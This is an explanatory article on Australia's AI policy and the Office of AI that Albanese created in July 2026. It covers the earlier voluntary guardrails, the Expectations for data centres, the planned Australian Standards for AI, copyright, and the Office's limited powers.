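# Australia's Office of AI and planned AI laws: the July 2026 announcement and what followed

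## Australian AI policy before July 2026

The Office of AI is a unit of the Australian federal government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese established it on 15 July 2026 to coordinate AI policy and to design the Australian Standards for AI, a planned set of legal requirements for large data centres and for the training of AI models. The government aims to bring a bill for the standards to Parliament in early 2027. From 2019 until July 2026, the government relied on voluntary guidance for companies and on general laws that also cover AI, such as privacy and consumer protection law.

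### Who makes law in Australia

Australia is a federation of six states, which share power with a federal government, the Commonwealth. Two territories also govern themselves. The Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament can legislate, including copyright. The states manage land-use planning, which is not on the list, and most of the water supply. Local councils operate under state law. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

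Data centres fall under more than one level of government. State and territory governments control development approvals, as Mansour, Thomas and colleagues pointed out in *Great expectations* (2026), a note for the law firm Clayton Utz. The Commonwealth screens some of the foreign investment in the projects. In his speech of 15 July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese spoke of the "overlapping powers" of every level of government over location, energy and water.

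When the levels of government need to agree, the Prime Minister can convene National Cabinet, the meeting with the state premiers and territory chief ministers. It makes political agreements but cannot make law, so any agreement that needs legislation has to go through a parliament. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments, but before July 2026 most AI policy came from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

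### Data centres, megawatts and training

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network links they need. *Australia's expectations for data centres* (Hickin 2026) lists email, cloud storage, video streaming and business software as everyday services that depend on data centres. Some are co-location sites, where many customers rent space. Others are "hyperscale" centres for the largest cloud companies. The newest kind, sometimes called AI factories, contains mainly chips for AI work.

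A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a building draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount that one megawatt delivers over an hour. A data centre that steadily draws 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day and 876,000 MWh, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), all the data centres on the National Electricity Market, the grid of the eastern and southern states, used about 4 TWh in 2024, or about 2% of grid-supplied power. That is an average draw of roughly 455 MW, so one new 100 MW centre would increase it by more than a fifth. The market operator assumes in its planning that demand from data centres will triple by 2030.

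A solar farm can produce as many megawatt-hours in a year as a data centre consumes and still supply no megawatts at midnight.

Training an AI model means running large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it can happen in a different country from training. For example, a company can train a model in Texas on Australian novels and then serve Australian customers from a data centre in Sydney. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* makes a related distinction between developers, who train, build and test models, and deployers, who put them into products and services and monitor them there. A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers to use is a deployer.

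### Principles and guardrails, 2019 to 2024

The voluntary approach began on 7 November 2019 with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*. Under five of the eight principles, an AI system should do good for people and the environment, respect human rights and autonomy, treat people fairly, keep their data private and secure, and work reliably for its intended purpose. The other three were transparency, so that people can find out when AI affects them; contestability, so that people have a timely way to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them; and accountability, so that identifiable people answer for the results. The principles had no means of enforcement. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan and the bank offers no way to contest the decision, the bank has ignored the contestability principle but has not broken a law by doing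 so, although discrimination or consumer law may still apply.

Karen Andrews, then industry minister, launched the principles along with a trial by National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Microsoft. Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, dismissed the launch as a PR exercise that would not change what companies did, InnovationAus reported.

By 2024 the government partly agreed. That January, after a public consultation, it described a broad consensus that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published two documents. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) was guidance that any organisation could adopt at once. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) was a consultation paper on making almost the same measures compulsory in high-risk settings.

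The list consisted of ten "guardrails". In the voluntary version, an organisation should:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with an overall owner for its use of AI
2. identify and reduce risks, and keep reassessing them
3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test models and systems before use and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that a human can oversee the system and step in
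6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use or the outcome
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain
9. keep records from which outsiders can check compliance
10. consult the people with a stake in the system, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness

The compulsory version kept the first nine guardrails and replaced the tenth with conformity assessments, in which an organisation would have to demonstrate and certify that it complied. Certification only makes sense if somebody can withhold it, and nobody can do so under a voluntary standard. The voluntary text focused more on deployers because they made up most of the Australian businesses involved with AI. The department left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version.

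The case for mandatory rules had two parts. Submissions to the consultation overwhelmingly said that voluntary compliance with the 2019 principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources added that Australia had few rules aimed at the development of AI itself, whereas it did have such rules for gene technology and nuclear technology. Most existing law applied after something had gone wrong. The department argued that, with the most capable models, it might be too late to prevent a harm by the time anyone could foresee it.

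The department proposed two ways to decide which uses of AI would count as high-risk. Under the first, an organisation would consider the intended and foreseeable uses of its system and assess the risks to human rights, to health and safety, to a person's legal position or reputation, to groups, and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would also consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that screens job applications would be an obvious candidate, unlike software that plans parcel deliveries. At least one such screening system had systematically discriminated against women applying for engineering jobs.

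The second route was for advanced general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The department asked whether to define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with 10^25 or 10^26 operations as possible thresholds, or by another method, such as the advice of a scientific panel. Developers would have had to test the models for dangerous capabilities by trying to provoke failures. They would also have had to obtain their training data legally and disclose its sources.

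Parliament could put this into law by amending existing laws sector by sector, by passing a framework law and adjusting other statutes to fit it, or by passing a single AI Act for the whole economy.

### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

The government adopted none of the three options. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the Commission reasoned that existing technology-neutral laws could serve the same purpose and that new ones might discourage innovation. In October the government condensed the 2019 principles and the ten guardrails into the six practices of its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which are also voluntary. That month it ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining.

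The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 then settled the question until July 2026. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. The Therapeutic Goods Administration deals with AI in medical devices. Consumer law covers faulty AI products, and a Treasury review had found that it protects buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of anything else. Criminal law covers sexual deepfakes shared without consent.

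There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. A regulator that already knows hospitals is probably better placed to judge a diagnostic tool than a new AI agency would be, and a law that does not name a technology does not become outdated when that technology does. The gap, which the department had identified fifteen months earlier, is that sector laws mostly apply to a use or a harm, so they do little to regulate a general-purpose model while a company is still training it.

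Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision against mandatory guardrails "a major reversal". Albanese's Labor government had also rejected the standalone AI legislation that Ed Husic, a former Labor industry minister, had pushed for, according to AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released*. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, noted that the official plan to keep Australians safe consisted of one section, the seventh of nine "actions". However, the department said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if existing law proved too weak against bad actors or broader harms.

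The plan was at least as much about investment as about safety. Between 2023 and 2025, companies had announced data centre projects that could grow to more than $100 billion (all sums are in Australian dollars). Amazon planned to spend $20 billion. Firmus was initially spending $4.5 billion on a project that it said could reach $73.3 billion. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted more such investment, and promised to work with the states on national principles for data centres.

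The one new safety body was the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced on 25 November 2025, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. It tests and monitors frontier models (the most capable ones), reports its findings to ministers and regulators, and works with similar institutes abroad. In its reply to a Senate committee on AI, the Australian Government (2026) put the institute's budget at $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and $7.9 million a year after that, and said the institute "will not be a regulator". If its staff found that a new model gave dangerous help to criminals, they could warn a minister or a regulator but could not order the company to withdraw it. The regulator would need an existing law to act under. The institute was in place by mid-July 2026, when the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) referred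 to its "recent establishment".

### The March 2026 Expectations

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the promised principles for data centres, *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), on 23 March 2026. They apply to new or expanded co-location sites, hyperscale centres and AI factories. Small "edge" sites and a company's own on-site computer rooms are exempt. The document sets no megawatt threshold.

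Expectation 1 is to put Australia's national interest first by protecting sensitive data, preparing for threats and disruptions, controlling access to the building and its systems, and dealing openly with local communities.

Expectation 2 concerns electricity and is the most detailed. New centres should not push up energy prices. Developers should secure "new and additional" clean generation or storage to offset their demand, cover their share of the cost of power lines, use energy efficiently, and help the grid by cutting or shifting their use at peak times. The department also warned against speculative proposals that slow the queue for approvals. Ayres, Bowen and Charlton used stronger words when they announced the document in *An Australian approach to AI*. The three ministers expected operators to "underwrite" new renewable supply, that is, to commit money or a long-term purchase so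 that someone can finance and build a new power plant. Under the department's wording, a developer could apparently offset its demand with a battery, which stores energy but generates none. The department also did not specify how much of a centre's demand the new supply has to match.

Expectation 3 is about water. Developers should choose efficient cooling, use non-drinking water where possible, and talk early to water utilities, communities and First Nations peoples about location. They should also pay their share of the cost of pipes and other infrastructure, plan for drought, and report their water use.

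Under Expectation 4, operators should provide secure, well-paid jobs and apprenticeships, and cooperate with unions and training providers. Expectation 5 applies to the big providers of computing power, including large cloud companies and "neoclouds" (newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips). They should give Australian start-ups, researchers and not-for-profits access on favourable terms, base engineers and researchers in the country, and buy from Australian suppliers.

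Some of this was already law. As examples, Mansour and colleagues cited the National Electricity Rules, which make large users pay connection costs, and the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers the protection of data. They also observed that the focus was on the buildings rather than the AI models that run inside them.

For everything else, the Commonwealth's only means of influence was to give priority in its own regulatory assessments to the proposals that best fitted the Expectations. Energy-intensive proposals that did not fit would not get priority. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented priority as the return for meeting the Expectations, and there were no penalties for failing to meet them. If a developer planned a 200 MW centre on the edge of Sydney with no new generation behind it, its application for foreign investment clearance, for example,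 might wait behind that of a rival with a wind farm under contract. The state could still approve the building, and a developer that needed nothing from the Commonwealth would lose nothing. The ministers said they would work with the states to build the Expectations into state processes, but in March they had not yet done so.

### Why the pressure grew by mid-2026

The scale of the projects companies had announced added to the pressure on the government. They would need land, grid connections and water within a few years, and the government could bargain only with a place in the queue. It was unclear how much water data centres would need. ESD News' *Australia has set new expectations for AI data centres* cites one industry estimate that they use less than 0.1% of Australia's water. It also gives projections from the Water Services Association of Australia that they will use about 1.9% of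 Sydney's supply by 2030 and between 15 and 20% by 2035, and reports that developers were already asking utilities for 5 to 40 million litres a day. Much depends on the cooling technology, so use may never reach the upper figures, but utilities still have to consider them when planning pipes and reservoirs. In New South Wales, which includes Sydney, a parliamentary inquiry was already examining how to regulate data centres.

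The other weak point was the record of voluntary rules. In Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney law professor and a critic of the December plan, said that aspiration and voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". According to FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026), Husic argued on the eve of the July announcement that self-regulation had failed for a couple of decades and would fail again for financial reasons, since no AI company would adopt guardrails while its rivals went without. If he is right, better-written guidance would not have helped, because each firm's decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

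Some companies pressed the government for certainty more than for regulation. The AI developer Anthropic had told the government that investment in AI development and infrastructure would depend on a clear copyright policy, while writers, musicians and news publishers wanted assurance that nobody could train models on their work without permission. The December plan had ruled out one copyright option without specifying a replacement. Jobs were another concern. Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that "everyone's worried" about jobs for graduates, even though a government study that July had found no mass layoffs from AI.

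It is hard to tell from outside how much each of these factors influenced the government. Albanese conceded in July that the response so far had been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and called that natural for a technology that affects every department. FBC News listed three concerns behind the change: the rules for using AI, data centres, and the protection of Australian intellectual property. Only the first had much to do with the high-risk uses the government had tried to define in 2024.

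## What the Prime Minister announced on 15 July 2026, and his argument for it

Albanese gave the speech at the University of Sydney. The same day he issued a media release with Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology. That evening Albanese told the ABC, in *Television interview*, that cabinet had approved the plan earlier that week. The announcement consisted mostly of promises.

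### One office and a list of promises

The one thing Albanese did on the day was to set up the Office of AI, and he needed no new law for that.

Albanese promised two kinds of legislation. The first, the Australian Standards for AI, would turn the March 2026 Expectations into a single mandatory framework. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection and be "net-generators", which put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. They would also have to build renewable generation and firming (storage or on-demand generation for when wind and solar output is low), use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The second would ensure that writers, musicians, artists and journalists keep ownership and control of their work. He wanted the agreement of the premiers and chief ministers at National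 Cabinet in August before introducing any bill.

The rest stayed with other ministers or was left for later. The employment minister would keep talking to employers and unions about AI at work, and the education minister was meeting state counterparts that day about AI in schools. The Treasurer remained responsible for AI's role in productivity, and the communications minister for the design of a "digital duty of care". Defence and national security remained with the Deputy Prime Minister and the home affairs minister. A statement of priorities for consumer safety was due "in coming weeks", according to the release. Albanese promised a law on copyright, but the Attorney-General was still consulting on what it should contain.

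Albanese avoided a commitment on jobs. When the ABC's interviewer asked whether he supported the unions' demand for enforceable agreements to consult workers before a business introduces AI, he pointed to existing workplace bargaining. Ayres said more directly in *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing* that the legislation would set standards for large data centres, and that workplace questions would stay with the ministers who already handled them.

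The speech and the release that Albanese issued with his two ministers do not quite match.

| Subject | Speech | Media release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The government aims to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027 | The government expects the standards to become law early in 2027 |
| Power supply | Underwrite new supply and be a net generator | Underwrite new supply; no net-generator rule |
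| Peak demand | No mention | Reduce power use when the grid needs it |
| Water | Minimise use and pay for extra infrastructure | Be as water-efficient as possible |
| Location | The standards will set rules on where centres go | The Commonwealth will work with the states on suitable locations |
| Creators | Ownership and control, including control of the price | Ownership and control; no mention of price |
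| AI training | No rules apart from creators' control | Part of the new regulatory framework |

Some of these differences probably come from condensing a long speech into a page, but others would matter in a statute. A net generator over a whole year can still draw full power on a windless evening, so the duty to cut demand adds a limit that the net-generator rule lacks. The difference in timing also matters, because a bill that enters Parliament in February may pass months later or never.

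### The argument in six steps

Albanese did not set out his case as a formal argument, but it has a clear structure:

1. AI needs a physical footprint of land, energy and computing power.
2. Australia has what investors look for, including space, sunlight, skilled graduates, a trustworthy legal system and a stable democracy.
3. Australia can therefore set the terms on which companies build.
4. It has to set them before they build.
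5. One set of national terms works better than separate deals with states and councils.
6. Clear terms attract investment.

He called the need for a physical footprint "the advantage of geography". His larger aim was for companies to develop frontier models in Australia, so that the country would be more than a "data warehouse" for products made elsewhere.

### How much leverage land and power give

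AI needs data centres, and a data centre in Queensland has to obey Australian law. However, the companies would bring most of the computing power on Albanese's list themselves. Charlton told Walker (2026), in *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI*, that Australia's clusters of the most advanced AI chips had chips in the low thousands, compared with tens of thousands in a big American data centre. Foreign data centres therefore handled a large part of Australia's demand.

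Australia contributes land, energy and political stability, which other countries can also offer. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, pointed out in Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* that Canada, Japan and Norway were heavily promoting themselves as places to train models. He added that AI companies were already planning their computing sites for 2027 and 2028.

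A host country's bargaining power depends on how much worse off a company would be at its next-best site. If a site in Queensland were worth $500 million more to a company than one in Norway, Australia could impose conditions costing the company up to $500 million without driving it away. Charlton seemed to accept this limit when he told Walker that Australia could be selective "up to a point".

The margin seems fairly large. In *Speech to Sydney Institute*, given before the July announcement, Charlton said that Australia ranked second in the world as a destination for data centres in 2024, behind the United States. He thought a company investing $10 billion would mainly fear that the asset might become stranded during its 30-year life, which makes stability very valuable. Some alternatives were also becoming less available. ADM+S noted that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data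 centres hours before Albanese spoke, and Charlton counted 11 American states that had imposed or were considering moratoriums.

The cost of the obligations may also be modest compared with what the companies earn. Charlton roughly estimates that, of each dollar customers spend on AI services, 5 to 10 cents pays for energy and less than 10 cents for data centre infrastructure. Chips account for another 20 to 30 cents, and most of the rest goes to the company that makes the model. If the new rules raised energy and infrastructure costs by half, the increase would be less than 10 cents for each dollar customers now spend.

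Against this, The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026) argued in March that Australia needs AI companies more than they need Australia. A company that rejects the terms loses a site, but it can train its models elsewhere and keep its Australian customers. The article added that models trained overseas use Australian creative work anyway, so driving training away does little to protect the people who made that work.

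Training is easier to move than the work of running a finished model, because no customer is waiting for a reply. But distance is becoming less of an obstacle to running models too. Charlton told Walker that AI agents, which may work on a task for minutes at a time, can tolerate a delay in the connection. He presented this as an opportunity for Australia to serve customers in India and elsewhere, but it also allows data centres in Asia or America to serve more of Australia's demand.

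Events in September suggest that companies distinguish between training AI models and running them. Anthropic signed its first long-term Australian lease on 16 September, in a data centre project of about $30 billion more than 200 km west of Brisbane, according to The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026). It will run its Claude models there. That same week, an OpenAI executive warned that the company could not invest in training centres under Australia's copyright settings. Anthropic signed despite the prospect of strict energy and water rules. However, the site should open in 2027, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), and may be far enough advanced to escape those rules, so the lease is limited evidence that they do not deter companies.

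It is also unclear what Australia would gain from the leverage. Wroe hoped for access to the most powerful models, which the United States might become reluctant to share even with allies. He compared this to Pine Gap, the base in central Australia that uses American technology to collect intelligence and gives Australia a share of it. Foreign investment approvals could require a company to give Australians reasonable access to any model it trains in the country. The analogy is imperfect because Pine Gap's value depends on Australia's geography, while a model trained in Queensland would be just as good if it were trained in Norway.

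The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* made the related objection that a data centre on Australian soil does not by itself give Australia control. Models and expertise may stay overseas, and foreign boards may still decide on access and prices. Australia would then have supplied the land, water and electricity without gaining much say over the technology. This does not refute Albanese's argument, but it means the government would have to ask for research partnerships or reserved computing time as well as clean power.

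### The comparison with the social media ban

Albanese cited Australia's ban on social media for under-16s as proof that a middle-sized country can set a standard for the world. When he announced it in September 2024, critics told him it was too late, too hard to implement and opposed by companies too powerful to take on. By July 2026, he said, more than 20 countries had introduced or were introducing their own age restrictions. He thought AI was a bigger challenge, but that Australia was addressing it earlier and that its geography was an advantage.

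The comparison is weakest on geography. The ban applies to services that people use in Australia, so a platform cannot escape it by moving its servers overseas and would have to give up its Australian market. But a company that dislikes the rules for data centres can build its data centres in another country and still sell to Australians.

The ban is a better precedent for rules on how companies offer AI to Australians. If the law set safety requirements for chatbots that children use, for example, an American developer would have to meet them or withdraw the product, wherever it had trained the model. But the July announcement left consumer safety, including the risks chatbots pose to children, to other processes.

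The ban supports the claim that Australian laws can influence other governments, but that influence may make negotiations harder. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The Queenslander that companies lobby in Australia because its digital laws set precedents, even if they have little intention of training models there. A company that expects other countries to copy an Australian rule has more reason to resist it than the size of the Australian market would suggest. Walsh also thought that the companies' investments in data centres gave them leverage over the government on copyright, whereas Albanese had described the government as having leverage over the companies.

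Albanese had said that the ban would send a signal. Eduardo Velloso, a computer scientist at the host university, replied in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026) that the ban's problems had turned out to be in its implementation. He expected AI standards to be difficult to implement too, since they have to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology and specific enough to enforce.

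### Why the terms have to come first

Albanese said that Australia could not let companies build whatever they wanted, wherever they wanted, and then reopen negotiations. Charlton had already made this argument in more detail, beginning with the example of natural gas. Australia built its gas export industry before securing supply at home, and households and factories ended up paying more for Australian gas. The government has since moved to reserve some of it for domestic use, about a decade after prices rose.

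He pointed to the same pattern abroad. In PJM, the largest electricity grid in the United States, the independent market monitor blamed data centres for 63% of one year's surge in capacity prices (payments to power stations for being available), or more than US$9 billion. Ireland attracted the technology companies first, and its regulators required new centres to bring renewable power only after the grid around Dublin had run out of spare capacity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and later resumed approvals for the most efficient and greenest projects.

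These cases support early rules, but they do not show that late rules are useless. Singapore, for example, improved its terms for the next round of centres. In one respect a government has more bargaining power after construction, because the company can no longer threaten to take its $20 billion building elsewhere. But using that power will frighten the next investor, who wants assurance for 30 years. A few choices, such as a site next to a primary school, are also nearly irreversible. Gas is also a limited model because a company that disliked the terms could not have moved the gas field.

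Albanese said in *Radio interview* that the rules would apply only to new proposals because "You can't retrofit", and that the centres already under construction tended to be smaller. This gives developers a reason to get their projects approved before the rules begin. By Charlton's count, 44 projects in New South Wales alone were seeking 11 gigawatts of capacity, nearly four times the output of the country's largest coal-fired power station, though many of them may never go ahead. De Silva, Shteyman and Ikonomou reported in *New rules for AI as critics lash 'energy vampires'* that Greenpeace wanted a moratorium until the rules began. If the terms have to be set before the centres are built, that demand is harder to dismiss.

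### One set of terms or eight

Albanese warned that if Australia entered the market as a collection of states, councils and companies, others would write the rules. In his *Television interview*, he compared data centres with sporting events, whose operators ask one state for a bigger incentive and threaten to go to another. In his August *Address to the Business Council of Australia*, he argued against having "eight different systems", one for each state and self-governing territory.

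Jason Falinski, a former MP for the opposition Liberal Party, debated Gorman, the assistant minister to the Prime Minister, on Sky News on 20 July (Gorman 2026, *TRANSCRIPT*). Falinski said that competition between states was good because it pushed governments to work faster, and that approvals took 144 days in New South Wales, 71 in Queensland and one in Texas.

Both could be right. States can compete by processing applications quickly, which costs residents little, or by requiring developers to provide less power and water infrastructure, which may cost residents a lot. A national minimum could stop the second kind of competition without affecting the first. But it could not stop a company from playing Australia off against Canada, as Albanese says happens between Brisbane and Melbourne, because National Cabinet has no authority over other countries.

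### Certainty in return for conditions

Albanese answered the objection that companies would go elsewhere by saying that investors look mainly for certainty, which clear national rules would provide. The government also promised faster approval decisions and a simpler way to verify compliance. Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future* described the trade as faster approvals in return for developers showing that they meet the conditions.

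Saving time may well be worth more to a developer than the conditions cost. According to a report Walker cited from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, it takes about 33 months to get a data centre running in Australia and 24 in the United States. He also estimated that a 100 MW centre could earn about US$200 million in its first month. At that rate, a nine-month delay would postpone US$1.8 billion in revenue, though he doubted that earnings would stay so high. Charlton answered that predictability also mattered, since a company can schedule the delivery of its chips around a slow process but not around one that stops without warning.

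This reply works only if approvals become faster, and the speech set no target in days or months. It also gave few details of the standards, so developers knew that binding conditions were coming but not yet what they would be. In *The AI opportunity Australia needs to take* (Black, 2026), the Business Council of Australia's chief executive welcomed the attention to AI but warned that the wrong policy settings would push investment and jobs away.

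An interviewer asked Albanese whether he would let Anthropic walk away rather than give in on copyright. He would not say, and answered that he was confident of significant investment. Anthropic, which had proposed investing $21.6 billion, told de Silva and colleagues that it took seriously its responsibility to meet the government's terms.

Albanese also said the goal was not to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. He wanted the flexibility to learn from other countries and deal with problems as they arose. That is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but it conflicts with the promise of certainty. If ministers can adjust the standards without going back to Parliament, a company planning a 30-year investment will want to know how much they can change, and whether the changes would apply to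 a centre it has already built.

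## The Office of AI: its place, tasks and powers

The Office of AI is a unit inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Albanese created it by announcement, without Parliament's involvement. Australian governments routinely open and close such units, because organising the public service is part of the executive's ordinary power. The Office therefore has no statute of its own, no legal powers and no guaranteed independence, and a future prime minister could close it or move it to another department just as quickly. A body created by Parliament is much harder to remove. In 2014 the Abbott government could not get the Senate to pass its bill to abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy law.

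The Office of AI is separate from the Prime Minister's Office, whose political staff leave when the Prime Minister does. The department employs public servants, who stay on under the next Prime Minister.

### What the Office is supposed to do

The government has described the Office's job in slightly different ways. In his speech, Albanese said it would coordinate the design of the standards and bring together the AI work of other ministers. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in a joint media release that it would speed up the standards' implementation, although there was no law to implement yet. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's web page, *Office of AI*, says the Office will work across agencies to "design and legislate" the standard and "unlock AI training in Australia". Only Parliament can legislate, so in practice the Office has to work out the policy, get cabinet to agree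 to it and instruct the lawyers who draft the bill.

The phrase about unlocking AI training is the surprising one, because Albanese did not list this among the Office's tasks in the speech, though he did say he wanted more companies to develop AI in Australia. The word "unlock" suggests that something now prevents training. Copyright law is the obvious candidate, along with slow approvals and a shortage of power. Yet the same web page includes a promise of strong copyright protections for Australian creators. The two aims are compatible if the Office can find a licensing arrangement that both creators and AI companies accept. But unlocking training is also a goal in itself, so the Office would fail at one of its official tasks if the new law satisfied creators but no company then trained a model in Australia.

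### Leadership, staff and budget

Fergus Hanson leads the Office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026) already listed him on 23 July, eight days after the announcement. It showed one assistant secretary under him, Peter Good, whose branch did not yet have a title. (Assistant secretary is the most junior of the three senior ranks below the head of a department.) The Office's entries were the same when the department updated the chart on 3 August. The updated chart showed two senior officials in the Office of AI and five in the department's Office for Women: an executive director, a first assistant secretary and three assistant secretaries.

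The chart for the Prime Minister's department seems to place the Office in the Governance and Corporate Group, next to an in-house consulting service. The branch for industry, science and digital policy remains in a different group, under its own assistant secretary. The department therefore has at least two teams with an interest in AI.

The government does not appear to have published the Office of AI's staff numbers or budget. Senators can ask for both at Estimates hearings, where they question officials about spending. The roughly $30 million reported in Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* is for the AI Safety Institute. New South Wales disclosed more about its own Office for AI, which helps state departments use the technology responsibly. iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director* reported that the state office was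 recruiting 13 more people and would run as a two-year trial.

### How it differs from the other AI bodies

The Office of AI advises the government on what the law should be. It does not have the powers of a regulator, which applies the law to particular companies and can usually demand documents, inspect sites, and impose penalties or ask a court to do so.

The AI Safety Institute tests models and is not a regulator either. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), it belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and its general manager is Kate Conroy. Neither the speech nor the release put the institute under the Office. In The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, Charlton said the institute would help identify future risks so the government could respond. If its tests showed that a new model could help criminals break into hospital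 computers, the Office might use that finding to argue for a new legal duty.

In April 2026, the industry department coordinated the Australian Government's reply to the Senate committee on AI and consulted the Prime Minister's department, among other agencies. For the standards, the Prime Minister's department now coordinates the work and consults the industry department. The industry department still has its own AI programs and the staff who wrote the March Expectations, and the Office is supposed to work closely with it.

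Ayres and Charlton also keep their jobs. Neither runs the Office, whose officials answer to Steven Kennedy, the head of the department, and through him to Albanese. But Charlton has another link to the centre of government, because Albanese made him cabinet secretary after the 2025 election (Middleton, 2026, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*).

The other ministers keep their parts of AI policy too:

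| AI matter | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- |
| Design of the Australian Standards for AI | The Office of AI, working with Ayres and Charlton |
| Industry policy and the AI Safety Institute | Tim Ayres |
| Electricity supply for data centres | The climate change and energy minister, with the states and energy market bodies |
| Copyright and AI training | Michelle Rowland, Attorney-General |
| Productivity | Jim Chalmers, Treasurer |
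| AI in the workplace | Amanda Rishworth, employment minister |
| AI in schools | The education minister, with state counterparts |
| Digital duty of care for online platforms | The communications minister |
| Defence and national security | The Deputy Prime Minister and Tony Burke, home affairs minister |
| The public service's own use of AI | The finance minister |

Albanese did not mention the public service's own use of AI in his speech. The finance minister launched the plan for it in November 2025, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), and a committee led by the Digital Transformation Agency deals with the riskier uses. If the Tax Office wanted to use AI to choose which people to audit, it would take the proposal to that committee. Albanese's list also had no minister for water, probably because the states manage most of it.

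### What a place at the centre gives the Office

The Office gets its influence over other departments from the ordinary work of the Prime Minister's department, which runs the cabinet secretariat, advises the Prime Minister on other ministers' proposals before cabinet discusses them, and manages relations with the states. If Hanson asks another department for a draft by Friday, officials there know the Prime Minister may ask for an explanation if it is late.

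That authority is political. The Office has no legal power to give orders to other departments, which answer to their own ministers. Hanson's requests would count for much less if Albanese lost interest in AI or a successor had other priorities.

Suppose a large data centre in western Sydney has promised to cool its computers with recycled water, but during a January heatwave it uses two million litres of drinking water a day instead. If the company made the promise only to comply with the March Expectations, it has broken no law. The state can enforce the promise if it is a condition of the centre's state planning approval, and the water utility can enforce it if it is part of its contract with the company. The Office could phone the company, brief Albanese and use the episode to argue for a stricter rule in the bill. It could not demand the meter readings or fine the owner, and it could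 not withdraw the centre's licence because it never issued one.

Once the standards are law, somebody will need powers to enforce them. The July announcement promised a simpler process for verifying compliance but did not name the body that would run it. Parliament could choose an existing regulator, a new one, the states or a federal department. The Office could take on the role even as part of a department, since Treasury officials already monitor the conditions that the Treasurer can legally impose on foreign investment approvals. But officials would have a conflict of interest if they had to attract companies to train AI in Australia and also penalise those companies for breaching the standards.

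The Office would be much more useful in a dispute between two departments. Suppose the Attorney-General's Department wants AI companies to get permission from every copyright owner, while the industry department wants a law that lets the companies use the works for a fixed payment. The Office could call the officials together, find out where they disagree and write up the options with their costs. If they still could not agree, it could brief Albanese and the question could go to cabinet. Cabinet's decision would bind both ministers, and the Attorney-General would then normally take any change to the Copyright Act through Parliament.

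The Office cannot decide such a dispute itself, and the Attorney-General's officials might not see it as neutral, because the Office has been instructed to unlock training. The disagreement is also partly between politicians, and better paperwork will not settle it. Middleton reported that some people in the Labor Party wanted to attract AI companies with light regulation and legal exemptions, while others "were more inclined to put the whole thing in a box". Rowland was still working on the copyright overhaul in late August, but the Office had been open for only six weeks, which was too early to expect a result.

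### More bureaucracy or better coordination?

Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, said the Office would simply create more bureaucracy and that the country should concentrate on getting access to the best AI for cyber defence, de Silva and colleagues reported. 白 (2026), in *澳大利亚政府成立AI办公室*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that Taylor also said Australia had a huge opportunity to raise incomes and living standards by becoming more competitive, and that creating more positions in Albanese's office was not the way to do it.

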